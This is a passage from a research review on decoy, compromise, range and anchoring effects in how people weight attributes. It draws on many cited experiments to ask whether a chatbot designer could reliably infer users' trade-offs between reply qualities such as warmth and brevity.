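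Katsimpokis and colleagues applied both methods to five published studies that had each tested all three effects, with 738 participants in total. The methods disagreed in 4 of the 15 cases. With the sounder method, two similarity effects and one compromise effect disappeared, and one compromise effect appeared. Its results differed from the conclusions of the original articles, which had used various tests, in 2 of 12 cases. The decoy effect was unaffected, because so few people choose a decoy that the two sets have similar totals.

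The researchers then tested the decoy effect using absolute rather than relative shares. If regularity holds, adding a decoy cannot raise the share of A or B above its share in a straight choice between the two. Those straight-choice shares add up to 100%, so A's share when a decoy favors A and B's share when a decoy favors B cannot average more than 50%. In three of four studies the average was above 50%, though the effect was smaller than when measured by relative share. In the fourth, where people judged the areas of rectangles, the effect disappeared. A published reversal of the decoy effect, also with perceptual stimuli, disappeared under the same kind of test.

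### Changing the display

By 2021 there were many reports that decoy and compromise effects depended on how the options were displayed. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, describes experiments that presented the same information in two table layouts. People showed both effects when each option had its own row, but when each option had its own column, the decoy effect was weak or absent and the compromise effect reversed.

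Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the decoy effect on a much larger scale in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. In a registered report, a journal accepts the study plan before the researchers collect the data, so they can't choose their analysis to suit the results. The team recruited 2,293 Americans online, of whom 1,996 made 12 choices each from sets of three. The products were highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars. The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two formats (numbers or bar graphs), two layouts (grouped by attribute or by option) and all six orders of target, competitor and decoy.

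None of the conditions removed or reversed the effect. It was statistically significant in 23 of them, even after correcting for multiple tests. In the remaining one, the target's relative share was 54%, above the 50% that would mean no effect. The table shows how much the presentation mattered.

| Presentation | Target's relative share |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 62.3% |
| Bar graphs | 58.2% |
| Grouped by attribute | 60.3% |
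| Grouped by option | 60.2% |
| Order: decoy, target, competitor | 66.1% |
| Order: target, competitor, decoy | 56.1% |

The layout made no difference overall, which contradicts the earlier experiments on the decoy effect. The order of the options mattered more than the format, and the effect was weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy, perhaps because people then compared the target with the decoy less often.

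These are relative shares, but the effect also holds for absolute shares, which is a stricter test. Only about 6% of choices went to the decoy, so the target's absolute share averaged about 57%, still above the 50% maximum under regularity.

However, Hasan and colleagues did not test the main claim of the 2014 critics. A bar graph of a laptop's battery life still gives a precise measurement, unlike a photograph of a hotel room or a sip of a drink. So do the scatterplots in Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), which produced a decoy effect in two experiments and an inconclusive result in a third. Hasan and colleagues also used only hypothetical choices, and they did not test the compromise effect, so their results do not challenge its reported reversal in some tables.

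The choice of products mattered too. Highlighters and paper towels, which the researchers took from an earlier study with strong decoy effects, produced a significant effect in 20 of the 24 conditions. Apartments, laptops and cars, with newly invented figures, did so in only 11, although they supplied more data. The new products were rated on the same 1–10 scale for both attributes. Hasan and colleagues cite research showing that a shared scale weakens the effect, because people can then compare the two attributes directly. Scores for a chatbot's warmth and brevity would probably share a scale too.

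Reversals can also occur with numbers. Hasan and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Liu and Trueblood in which people chose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length. Adding a decoy slightly reduced the target's relative share. Liu and Trueblood tried many formats, and none produced the usual effect.

### First choices and second thoughts

In *Fast Then Slow* (*Management Science*), Crosetto and Gaudeul asked participants to find the option with the highest objective value. Participants had an incentive to choose quickly but could revise their choice later. In the first seconds they favoured the decoy's target, but as they revised their choices, the effect disappeared or became much smaller. It survived only when the main options were equally good.

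The same study found a reversed compromise effect, in which people were less likely to choose an option when it was the middle one. This effect also rose and then fell. Crosetto and Gaudeul suggest that such effects may come from quick rules of thumb that people abandon when they have the time and incentive to think.

Spektor and colleagues, however, report that decoy and compromise effects are larger when experimenters set longer deadlines. When people choose their own pace, slower choices also show a larger decoy effect. Across eight experiments, the fastest choices showed a reversed decoy effect.

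This may be because Crosetto and Gaudeul's participants were usually looking for an option that really was the best, so more thought could lead them to it. In most decoy experiments, the main options are closely matched and there is no right answer, so more time may only give people more chance to notice that the target beats the decoy. This would fit Simonson's idea that people who are unsure look for reasons, and it would explain why the effect survived among equally good options. But Crosetto and Gaudeul's study used options with objective values, so it can't show whether people would revise a choice between a warm reply and a brief one.

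### How realistic are the experiments?

In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects from 129 articles in leading marketing journals. Only 30 tests (7%) involved real purchases, meaning that at least some participants paid for what they chose and received it. Seven (2%) took place in a real shop or another natural setting, and a quarter used realistic options. Real purchases were involved in 10 of the 169 tests of the decoy effect, 17 of the 134 tests of the compromise effect, and none of the 16 tests of background contrast.

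Lang cites one study in which real purchases strengthened the decoy effect, two in which they weakened the compromise effect and one in which they made no clear difference to it. The option to buy nothing also weakened the compromise effect, but results for the decoy effect conflict. One study found a stronger decoy effect when people could decline to buy, while another found a significant effect only when they had to choose.

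Lang also fairly points out that the 2014 sceptics made the options look more realistic but did not make people pay for them, so their failures to find decoy effects don't prove that decoys fail in shops. This objection matters less for steerable models, because a user who compares chatbot replies usually pays nothing for the one they pick. They also read the actual replies, which is closer to tasting a drink than to reading its quality rating.

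### Reversals, near-ties and fixed weights

A reversed decoy effect also conflicts with fixed weights. When the third bottle of water was added, Volvic's share fell from 70% to 52%, although only 2% of people chose the new bottle. Penta Water's share rose from 30% to 46%, which violates regularity as much as an ordinary decoy effect does.

An average effect of zero does not prove that weights are fixed, because opposite shifts can cancel out. Hasan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with rectangles that showed a small decoy effect overall. When other researchers analysed the six orders of presentation separately, they found a strong decoy effect in three, a strong reversal in two and little or no effect in one.

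Because the effect can reverse, simple corrections also fail. Suppose a designer subtracts 9 percentage points, roughly the average effect in Huber, Payne and Puto's original experiment, from the target's share whenever a decoy is present. For the gambles with numerical odds, this changes 37% to 28%, which is closer to the 21% who chose the target without a decoy. For the gambles with wheels, it changes an almost correct 35% to 26%. For the bottled water, it changes 52% to 43%, even further from the original 70%. The designer would first have to know the direction of the effect for each display and type of option.

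Where people can see or taste the options, though, the weak results support treating weights as roughly stable when a decoy is added or removed. The support is stronger when people start with a clear preference. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that the decoy literature had studied only people who were close to indifferent between the main options, and Huber, Payne and Puto agree that a clear preference weakens the effect. None of these experiments tested changes in the starting point, so their support for stable weights doesn't extend to such changes.

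If decoys change only close choices, the errors they cause in a person's estimated weights may be small. Suppose the long reply scores 8 for warmth and 3 for brevity, and the short one scores 4 and 9. The two tie for a user whose weight on warmth is 0.6. If adding a decoy for the long reply is worth an extra half point to it, the decoy changes the choice only of users whose weight on warmth is between 0.55 and 0.6. A designer who sees such a user pick the long reply will conclude that the weight is at least 0.6, which is too high by at most 0.05.

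But close choices are also the most useful for measuring weights precisely. If a user prefers one reply by a wide margin, their choice is compatible with a broad range of weights. To narrow the range, the designer has to offer replies that the user finds almost equally good, and a decoy is most likely to change the user's choice between such replies.

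## Does the way the question is asked change the weights people give?

A designer could avoid decoys by asking users for their weights instead of offering them choices. Decision analysts, who help organisations with problems such as where to build a gas plant, have asked people for weights since the 1970s. They use several methods, which should all give the same weights if a person's trade-offs are fixed.

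### Three ways to ask

Suppose someone is choosing between jobs that pay $25,000 to $35,000 a year and offer 10 to 20 days of vacation. An analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best, then needs a weight for each attribute. The table gives a sample question from each of three common methods for finding these weights, with invented but mutually consistent answers.

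| Method | Sample question | Answer | Weights (salary/vacation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance rating | If vacation has an importance of 10, how important is salary? | 25 | 71/29 |
| Swing weighting | How valuable is going from 10 to 20 vacation days, compared with going from $25,000 to $35,000? | 40% as valuable | 71/29 |
| Trade-off | One job pays $25,000 and has 20 vacation days. What would a job with 10 days have to pay to be just as good? | $29,000 | 71/29 |

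The trade-off question is a form of matching. The answer means ten days of vacation are worth $4,000, or 40% of the salary range, if every extra dollar counts equally.

The direct question is the easiest to answer, and the only one that includes no amounts of salary or vacation. The best-known version is SMART, a procedure Ward Edwards published in 1977. In SMART, people give the least important attribute a 10 and rate the others as multiples of it.

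### Doubling the range

The amounts matter because each weight applies to an attribute's whole range. If two attributes are weighted 50/50, going from worst to best on one is worth as much as going from worst to best on the other. Suppose the first attribute is vacation, and its range doubles because new jobs offer up to 30 days. If every day counts equally, going from worst to best on vacation is then worth twice as much, so the weights should become 67/33. Analysts call this requirement range sensitivity. In general, if an attribute's range grows by a factor of T, a weight of w should become Tw / (Tw + 1 − w).

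The person's preferences have not changed, and they would still give up the same amount of salary for another day off. But if they keep the weights at 50/50, each day counts for half as much as before, because it is now a twentieth of the range of days off instead of a tenth.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested whether people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. Students used SMART to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a liquefied gas plant, then did so again with a different range for one attribute. They were instructed to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. Only one was correct. But the required changes were usually under 20%, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden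 some sensitivity.

In their second, much simpler experiment, students read that somebody choosing among three cars gave fuel economy a weight of 0.67 and the car's heaviness a weight of 0.33. They then read that an invention had doubled every car's fuel economy, so the range went from 10–30 miles per gallon to 20–60. The correct new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students, 24 said the weights should not change, and five gave the correct answer. In a second group, who read that the weights should change, about twice as many students lowered the weight on fuel economy as raised it.

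Some of those who lowered the weight on fuel economy may have been right. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. Someone who cares about fuel bills should therefore put less weight on fuel economy after the doubling. The official answer is right only if every extra mile per gallon is worth the same. This argument doesn't justify the answer of the majority, who wanted no change.

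Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people think of importance as a stable property of an attribute, as when someone says that money always comes first. People may imagine a plausible range of their own and ignore the one they are given.

If so, questions that mention amounts should work better. Fischer compared all three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct ratings were insensitive to range, while swing and trade-off weights responded to it, but less than they should have. In one of the comparisons, which Baron describes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), the range of vacation days doubled from 10–20 to 5–25, but direct ratings of the importance of vacation days did not rise.

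Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results on an index of how fully people adjust their weights to attribute ranges, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment. Fischer's direct ratings scored 0.12, his swing weights 0.62 and his trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78. The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's 1993 study, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, was 0.34. They found that people adjusted too little with both methods they tested, and that asking directly for ratios was worse than estimating the weights by regression.

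Even an index of 0.62 can lead to a bad decision. In an example from Monat, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest is the worst, or joint worst, on everything except price. If the buyer scores each attribute from the worst of the three cars to the best, the cheapest car gets the top score on price for being $200 cheaper than the most expensive one, and beats it by 7 points to 3. With a full adjustment for range, the weight on price falls to 0.18 and the most expensive car wins easily. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

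Monat prefers to change the scales rather than the way people give weights. A car buyer uses experience, not the cars on offer, to decide which prices deserve a 0 and a 10, and the analyst then uses plain importance ratings. This suits people who already have a range in mind, but Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges.

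### Wrong weights or changing preferences?

People who fail to adjust a weight describe their preference incorrectly, but the preference itself may be steady. Researchers can check this by having people rate whole options and calculating the exchange rate from the ratings. That rate should stay the same when the range of prices changes, because an hour of travel is worth the same whatever other prices are on the page.

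Beattie and Baron did this in 1991 and found that the range had no effect on most of the exchange rates they examined. Monat correctly lists their study among those that found people insensitive to range, but in this task fixed preferences predict insensitivity. The range did have an effect for attributes such as exam grades, whose meaning depends on how everyone else did. Mellers and Cooke later found range effects even for attributes with a clear meaning, such as an apartment's distance from campus.

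Baron asked 53 people about buying a CD player for around $100 or a television for around $300. In some questions, the store was 90 minutes away, and people said how much more they would pay at a closer one. In others, the store was nearby, and they said how much longer they would travel for a lower price. The answers implied that an hour of travel was worth 1.8 to 2 times as much for the television as for the CD player. People seem to have judged a saving as a proportion of the price, although a dollar saved on a television buys no more than a dollar saved on a CD player.

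The trade-off also depended on which value people had to fill in. For the CD player, they would pay about $16 to save an hour, but when asked how much further they would travel to save $20, their answers valued an hour at about $40. Across the four such comparisons in the experiment, the second value was 1.4 to 2.6 times the first. Loss aversion predicts a gap in this direction if the question sets people's starting point, because they then give up money in one question and time in the other. If the money and the time both count fully as losses, the ratio is λ², which puts λ between 1.2 and 1.6.

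### The same settings after an update

Suppose a chatbot's designers score warmth and brevity from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the warmest or briefest reply the model can write. A user sets the weights to 50/50. The company then releases a version with twice the range of warmth, and the designers rescale the score so that 1 still stands for the warmest reply. Any given gain in warmth now adds half as much to the total, so the new version will give up only half as much brevity for it. The screen still shows 50/50, but the user would have to enter 67/33 to get the old trade-off back.

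Users probably wouldn't correct for this even if the company announced the change, since most of the students in the car experiment saw no need to. Fischer's results suggest the designers would do better to show users the coldest and warmest replies next to the longest and shortest ones, and ask which difference matters more. They would have to ask again whenever the scale changed.

### Choosing and matching

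The method of asking can also change the weights, even when the ranges stay the same. When people choose between options, they give more weight to the attribute they consider most important than when they match the options. Tversky and colleagues described this prominence effect in 1988, building on experiments Slovic published in 1975.

In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022), Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues tested this effect on 1,217 Swedish adults. In one problem, about 1,000 cancer patients will die within a year unless they are treated. One treatment costs 1,000,000 kronor per patient, and 1% of patients die during it. A second treatment is identical except that nobody dies from it and its cost is left blank. Participants filled in the cost that would make the two treatments equally attractive.

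Later in the survey, the same people saw the two treatments again, with their own figure in the blank, and had to choose one. Someone who wrote 1,200,000 had valued a 1% risk of death at 200,000 kronor, so they should have found the two options equally good. If people break ties at random, about half should choose each treatment. But 90% chose the safer one, and 94% did in a similar problem about a risk of paralysis. Among international experts on setting priorities in health care, the figures were 81% and 86%.

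Persson and colleagues excluded from these percentages anyone whose figure for the safer treatment was no higher than the cost of the riskier one, which removed 557 of the 1,217 Swedes from the cancer problem. They think most of those people were protesting against the question. The choices also show the direction of people's preferences but not their strength, because nobody had to say how much more the safer treatment could cost before they would switch.

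One explanation is that people use a reasoning strategy compatible with the task. When they choose, they only have to decide which option is better, and they can do that without arithmetic if, for example, nobody dies under one of them. When they match, they have to give a number, so they must consider how large each difference is. If this is right, the prominence effect should extend to other qualitative and quantitative questions, and *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that it does. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they matched options or priced them. Results from rating scales fell in between.

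People may also give an attribute more weight when they answer in its units, so cost would count for more when the answer is in kronor. This unit compatibility could contribute to the Swedish results, but the same research found that its effect is much weaker than the prominence effect in choices without risk.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers a rival explanation based on people's goals. People rely more on the prominent attribute when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal. Both explanations imply that a designer will find more weight on the prominent attribute, perhaps accuracy, by inferring weights from users' choices between replies than by having users match replies.

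Fischer found that people gave the most important attribute more weight when answering trade-off questions than when giving direct ratings or swing weights, so matching is not a neutral standard either.

### Choosing and naming a price

Researchers can also ask people how much they would pay for each option and infer that they prefer the one they would pay more for. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less*, an article in *Management Science*, reports 22 studies that compared this method with choice. It proposes that the other options on the page influence people less when they name a price because doing so makes them think of what similar things cost elsewhere. This should happen only if at least one attribute tracks market prices, as the size of an apartment does.

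Two experiments tested this with apartments. Apartment A had a 5-minute commute to work. Apartment B had a 15-minute commute but was better on another attribute. Some people also saw a third apartment that was slightly better than B on that attribute but had a 35-minute commute. The table shows how many preferred B to A.

| B's advantage over A | Chose B: without third apartment | Chose B: with it | Would pay more for B: without third apartment | Would pay more for B: with it |
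|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 51% | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| More recently renovated | 19% | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Closer to a supermarket (first experiment) | 48% | 64% | 47% | 61% |
| Closer to a supermarket (second experiment) | 49% | 65% | 48% | 57% |

Market rents vary with size and renovation, and for those attributes the third apartment changed people's choices but not the order of their prices. Distance to a supermarket hardly affects rents, and for that attribute the third apartment changed prices about as much as choices. The increases in the price columns fell just short of statistical significance in each experiment, but they did not differ reliably from the increases in choices.

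The third apartment also made B the middle option, so it was not a pure decoy. But the result was similar for restaurants where the added one was plainly worse than the target. The target had five stars and was 25 minutes away, its competitor had four stars and was 5 minutes away, and the decoy had five stars and was 45 minutes away. The decoy raised the share choosing the target from 30% to 52%, while the share willing to pay more for it went from 91% to 92%. That second share had little room to rise, a problem the renovation test doesn't have.

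Changing the wording also had little effect on how people ranked options by price. Students considered two lottery tickets, one with a 50% chance of winning $50 and one with an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10. When they chose which ticket to receive, 89% preferred the second. When they imagined owning both and chose which to give up, only 55% kept the second. Students who named prices ranked the second ticket higher about 91% of the time, whether they were buying or selling. However, some attempts to replicate the difference between choosing and giving up have failed.

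People's answers can be consistent without accurately reflecting their preferences. When people had only two apartments to choose from, 19% chose the recently renovated one, but 44% would pay more for it than for the other. When there were only two restaurants, 30% chose the five-star one, but 91% would pay more for it. Someone can prefer the restaurant around the corner and still offer more for a five-star dinner, because five-star dinners cost more.

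Another experiment suggests that some people were just working out the market price. British participants imagined moving to an American city where apartments rented for an average of either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. For a 475-square-foot apartment, the median they would pay was $712.50 in the cheaper city and $1,425 in the more expensive one, exactly the average rate multiplied by the area. The article argues that willingness to pay also reflects people's own preferences, and in a separate test people offered less than they thought the market price was. But if answers to price questions are stable because people rely on market prices, the exchange rate those answers reveal may also be largely the market's.

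Warmth and caution have no market price, so the supermarket rows are the better guide to how users would answer. Asking users to put a number on a warmer reply would probably give little protection against decoys. The article also found little protection against wording effects in a well-known problem about a deadly disease, whose two versions describe the same programmes as saving lives or as letting people die. The wording changed people's preferences about as much when they said what share of a government's budget should go to each programme as when they chose between the programmes.

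Scales other than money may work. When people said how many hours of community service they would do each month to live in each apartment, adding a third apartment again made no significant difference. The article proposes that a scale helps if people broadly agree on how much each level of an attribute is worth on it. Brevity might meet this condition, since a longer reply takes more minutes to read. Warmth and caution are less promising because people disagree about how much of each is worth having, and if users did agree, they would have little need for individual weights.

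### Where the question starts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers. In SMART, people start by giving the least important attribute a 10 and work upwards. In swing weighting, they usually start from the most important attribute and work downwards. If they don't move far enough, both methods make the weights too equal. In 2021, Rezaei found that people gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones in a task where the true weights were known.

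Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, compared these methods with one in which people judge every attribute against both the most and the least important. The two-sided method spread the weights further apart. The same team's earlier paper, *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (2021), studied a related tendency to give different attributes the same weight. Anchoring and equalising both flatten the weights, so it is hard to tell whether a flat set of weights comes from anchoring, equalising or a person who really cares about everything equally.

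Trade-off questions have a less obvious anchor. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500), commute (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to a shopping centre (100 to 500 metres). Most considered rent the most important, so the example here is someone who ranks rent first, commute second and distance to a shopping centre third.

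An analyst can use rent as the reference attribute and ask what rent cut from €1,500 would be as good as shortening the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres. Suppose the true answer is a rent of €1,050, but the person starts at €1,500 and stops too soon, at €1,140. The shorter commute then seems to be worth €360 a month instead of €450, and its weight is too low.

The analyst can instead use the shopping centre as the reference attribute and ask how much shorter the commute would have to be to match the full improvement in shopping distance. If the true answer is 5 kilometres and the person stops at 4, each kilometre seems more valuable than it is, and the weight on the commute is too high. The same failure to adjust therefore pushes the weight of the middle attribute in opposite directions, depending on which attribute is the reference. The averages followed this pattern.

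| Reference attribute | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

For someone with these average weights who ranks rent first and commuting second, commuting one kilometre less is worth about €41 a month by the first row and €54 by the second, assuming each additional euro or kilometre matters as much as the last. The differences for individuals could be much larger, with the weight on the middle attribute differing by 0.66 in the most extreme case.

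Anchoring may also explain part of the Swedish health-care results. Participants filled in the cost of the safer treatment beside a figure of 1,000,000 kronor. If they stayed too close to that figure, they understated what safety was worth to them, so the safer treatment seemed underpriced when they later made their choice. Persson and colleagues can't rule out a bias in the stated costs but consider it unlikely, because Slovic's earlier work found that biased matching did not cause the effect.

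The analyst's starting point also affects numbers other than the weights. Before weighting, the analyst has to find out how much each level of an attribute is worth, for example by asking which rent is halfway in value between €600 and €1,500. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun and colleagues report that the starting point biased the answers, and that offering an opposing anchor or no anchor reduced the bias.

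Sun and colleagues recommend using both reference attributes and finding the weights that best fit all the answers, as in the last row of the table. They conclude that this reduces anchoring. But a compromise between two sets of answers will tend to fall between them whether or not it is closer to the truth. With three attributes, the formula also always gives the least important attribute the same weight as in the second row. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show that the combined weights are more accurate.

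## Are there steady weights beneath the shifts, and should the shifts count as errors?

The people who answered Sun and colleagues' questions about apartments may not have had any true weights. Some researchers think people form their trade-offs as they answer, while others think people have steady ones that questions and choice sets disturb. The disagreement matters to a designer because a shift can only be an error if there is a true weight for it to depart from.

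### Preferences constructed while answering

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein are closely associated with the idea that people construct their preferences while answering, using what the situation supplies. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky argue for this view in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, on the grounds that ways of asking that should be equivalent often produce systematically different answers.

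Their best-known example uses two bets. One offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the other an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Most people choose the first bet, but most set a higher minimum selling price for the second. About half of participants contradict their own choices in this way, and researchers found the same pattern in a Las Vegas casino.

Slovic and colleagues explain this by the compatibility of units. Prizes are in dollars, so they count for more when people name a price. To measure the change in weights, they asked 77 students to predict the 1987 market value of 12 companies, either in dollars or as a rank, from each company's 1986 market value in dollars and its 1987 profit rank. Students who predicted in dollars gave the dollar figure a weight of 0.64, while those who predicted a rank gave it only 0.32. There was a right answer and a $75 prize for accuracy, so the students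 had good reason to use the same weights on both scales.

Some of this effect probably comes from anchoring on the number that is already in the same units as the prediction. In a similar study about predicting school results, people who predicted a grade favoured the pupil with the higher grade in 58% of conflicting pairs, compared with 42% for people who predicted a class rank. When people only had to say which pupil would do better, without giving a number, the figures were 56% and 49%, so the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 7.

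People may construct their preferences from values they already hold. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a person judges the options separately on each value they care about, works out how to trade those values off in the present context, and then decides. Someone could care about kindness and clarity all their life and still have no set way to trade one off against the other until a choice requires it.

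### Preferences discovered with practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have coherent preferences but have to discover them. On this view, answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and partly random, and they become consistent as people practise, get feedback and live with the consequences. Many laboratory experiments would then be testing people before their answers have become consistent. The sports-card traders fit this account, since they became less reluctant to part with items as they gained experience. The students in the mug experiment do not fit it, but they had little practice.

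### Steady preferences distorted by context

Two other theories start with steady valuations and add a process that distorts them. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), in *Salience*, begin with an ordinary weighted sum of attributes. A person then pays too much attention to whichever attribute stands out, which raises its weight. An attribute can stand out because it contrasts with the other options, differs from what the person remembers as normal, or is prominently displayed.

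They offer a formula for contrast. If an option has a value of a on some attribute and the average across the choice set is ā, the contrast is |a − ā| / (a + ā). The beers in the decoy experiments cost $1.80 and $2.60 and have quality ratings of 50 and 70, so price stands out slightly more than quality (0.083 against 0.077 for the $2.60 beer). People therefore overweight price, which favours the cheaper beer. Adding a decoy that costs $3.00 and has a quality of 70 raises the average price to $2.47, closer to the $2.60 beer's price. Quality now stands out more than price for that beer (0.050 against 0.026), so that beer becomes more attractive.

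The formula does worse with a decoy that costs $1.80 and has a quality of 40. Quality again stands out for the $2.60 beer, so the formula still favours that beer, but Huber and colleagues found that such decoys help the $1.80 one. Landry and Webb (2019) say in *Pairwise Normalization* that an earlier version of salience theory sometimes predicts the decoy effect and sometimes its opposite.

Landry and Webb base their own theory on neuroscience. The brain has a limited number of neurons, each with a limited range of activity, so it represents values relative to one another. They take a plain sum of attribute values and replace each value x with x / (x + y), where y is the other option's value on the same attribute. With more than two options, they add up the results of all the pairwise comparisons.

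The long chatbot reply scores 8 for warmth and 3 for brevity, and the short one scores 4 and 9. Under this rule, the long reply gets 8/12 + 3/12 = 0.92 and the short one gets 4/12 + 9/12 = 1.08. Landry and Webb prove that with two options and two attributes, the rule always picks the option whose scores have the larger product, so it matches the person in the first section who multiplied warmth by brevity.

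It also produces decoy effects. Two replies with scores of (8, 3) and (3, 8) tie. Adding a third reply with scores of (7, 2), which is worse than the first on both attributes, breaks the tie in the first reply's favor. Comparisons with the third reply add 1.13 to the first reply's total but only 1.10 to the second's.

If people do value options this way, they may have steady weights that can't be recovered from their choices. Suppose one person cares twice as much about warmth as another. The doubling appears in both the top and the bottom of each warmth fraction, so it cancels, and in this basic version of the model the two people make identical choices.

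The number of attributes matters more than how much the person cares about each. In research that Landry and Webb cite, job applicants gave job security more weight when it was split into personal security and the stability of the firm. The model predicts this because each part adds its own fraction to the total. A designer who replaced a warmth setting with separate settings for friendliness and empathy might similarly increase the weight given to warmth.

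### Learning from what is on offer

Changing one's choice when the options change can also be sensible. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004), in *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, describe a theory that Wernerfelt published in 1995 and developed with Prelec and Zettelmeyer in 1997. It assumes that people are unsure how much of an attribute they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. In this theory, they infer what others want from the range of products on sale, then place themselves within that range.

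For example, a new user may not know which level of warmth suits them but know that they like replies a little cooler than most people do. They take the 3 when offered replies with warmth scores of 3, 5 and 7, and the 5 when offered 5, 7 and 9. The user has applied the same knowledge both times, though an observer would see an inconsistent preference for warmth. Someone with average tastes would take the middle reply each time, which is the compromise effect. People can make similar inferences about quality, as when they assume a company chose its default because it works well.

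How reliable these inferences are depends on how the choice set was selected. If a program picked the three replies at random, they contain no information about other users, and someone who still chooses by position is making a mistake.

Choices alone may not show whether a shift reflects sensible inference or distortion. Kivetz and colleagues built models in which the choice set transforms people's steady valuations. They point out that such models can capture the compromise effect whichever explanation is correct.

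### What experience should do

The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about people who have had time to learn. Most of the predictions below are inferred from the theories, which were not designed to answer this question.

| Account | What may be steady | Expected result of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed preferences | Broad values, but perhaps no exchange rate | People may reuse a remembered answer, but a new kind of question can still shift it |
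| Discovered preferences | A coherent ranking | Context effects fade |
| Salience | The undistorted weights | Surprise fades, and people may learn to ignore distractions, but contrasts between the current options can remain |
| Pairwise normalisation | The value of each attribute level | Context effects remain, because people still compare the options |
| Inference from the choice set | Tastes relative to other people's | Context effects fade as people learn how much they want |

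Bordalo and colleagues give the example of an experienced driver, who isn't distracted when somebody suddenly appears on the pavement. They also mention the price of bottled water on a first visit to an airport, which presumably surprises people less by their tenth visit.

### Workers who did the jobs they chose

Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested whether context effects persist with experience. They ran two experiments with about 200 online workers each and excluded the least accurate fifth, which left 159 and 157 for analysis. The workers chose among jobs that involved counting circles or squares on a series of screens. The two main jobs were four screens of 12 shapes and three screens of 16. Both totalled 48 shapes, so the choice depended on whether one fewer screen was worth four more shapes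 on each.

In one block of 40 trials, workers only made choices. In another, they also had to do each job they chose, and accurate counting earned them a bonus. About half of them did the choice-only block first. In the first experiment, that group chose the four-screen job 51% of the time at first, but only about a third of the time once they had to do the jobs. Workers who did the jobs from the start preferred three screens throughout, even in the later choice-only block. The second experiment, with a different layout and scoring rule, produced a similar drop, from about 46% to 32%.

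So people learned something about their own trade-offs that lasted at least into the next block. Both Plott's account and the inference account predict that the context effects would then weaken.

Liu and Trueblood tested this by adding a third job. One had two screens of 24 shapes, which put the three-screen job in the middle. Another put the four-screen job in the middle. The middle job was chosen less often, although being in the middle usually helps an option. In the first experiment, in the group that began with choices only, a main job's share was on average 22 points lower when it was in the middle than when the other main job was. After the workers started doing the jobs, the gap was 26 points. Decoys also slightly reduced the share of the job they should have helped. Liu and Trueblood conclude that people still judge options relative to one another even after forming stable preferences.

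Liu and Trueblood suggest that the workers learned how much each attribute mattered but did not change how they compared the options. To see whether this could explain the results, they simulated a model that gives the number of screens a steady, larger weight and compares every job with the others on each attribute. The model reproduced the general pattern, including stronger reversals for the job people preferred, but only when advantages counted for more than disadvantages, the opposite of loss aversion. They present the simulations as a possible explanation. Another is that people find it hard to imagine the difference between 12 and 16 shapes.

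The reversed compromise effect is weaker evidence against fixed preferences than it seems. Workers who want as few screens as possible will choose the three-screen job when it is the shortest available and the two-screen job when it is offered. The three-screen job then loses share when it becomes the middle option, even if every worker has a fixed ranking. The figures fit this explanation. In the first experiment, before workers did the jobs they chose, the three-screen job got 49% of choices when the four-screen job was the only alternative. Adding the two-screen job cut that share to 23%, while the four-screen job's share hardly changed, from 51% to 47%. Neither main job gained share when a third job was added, so the results satisfy regularity.

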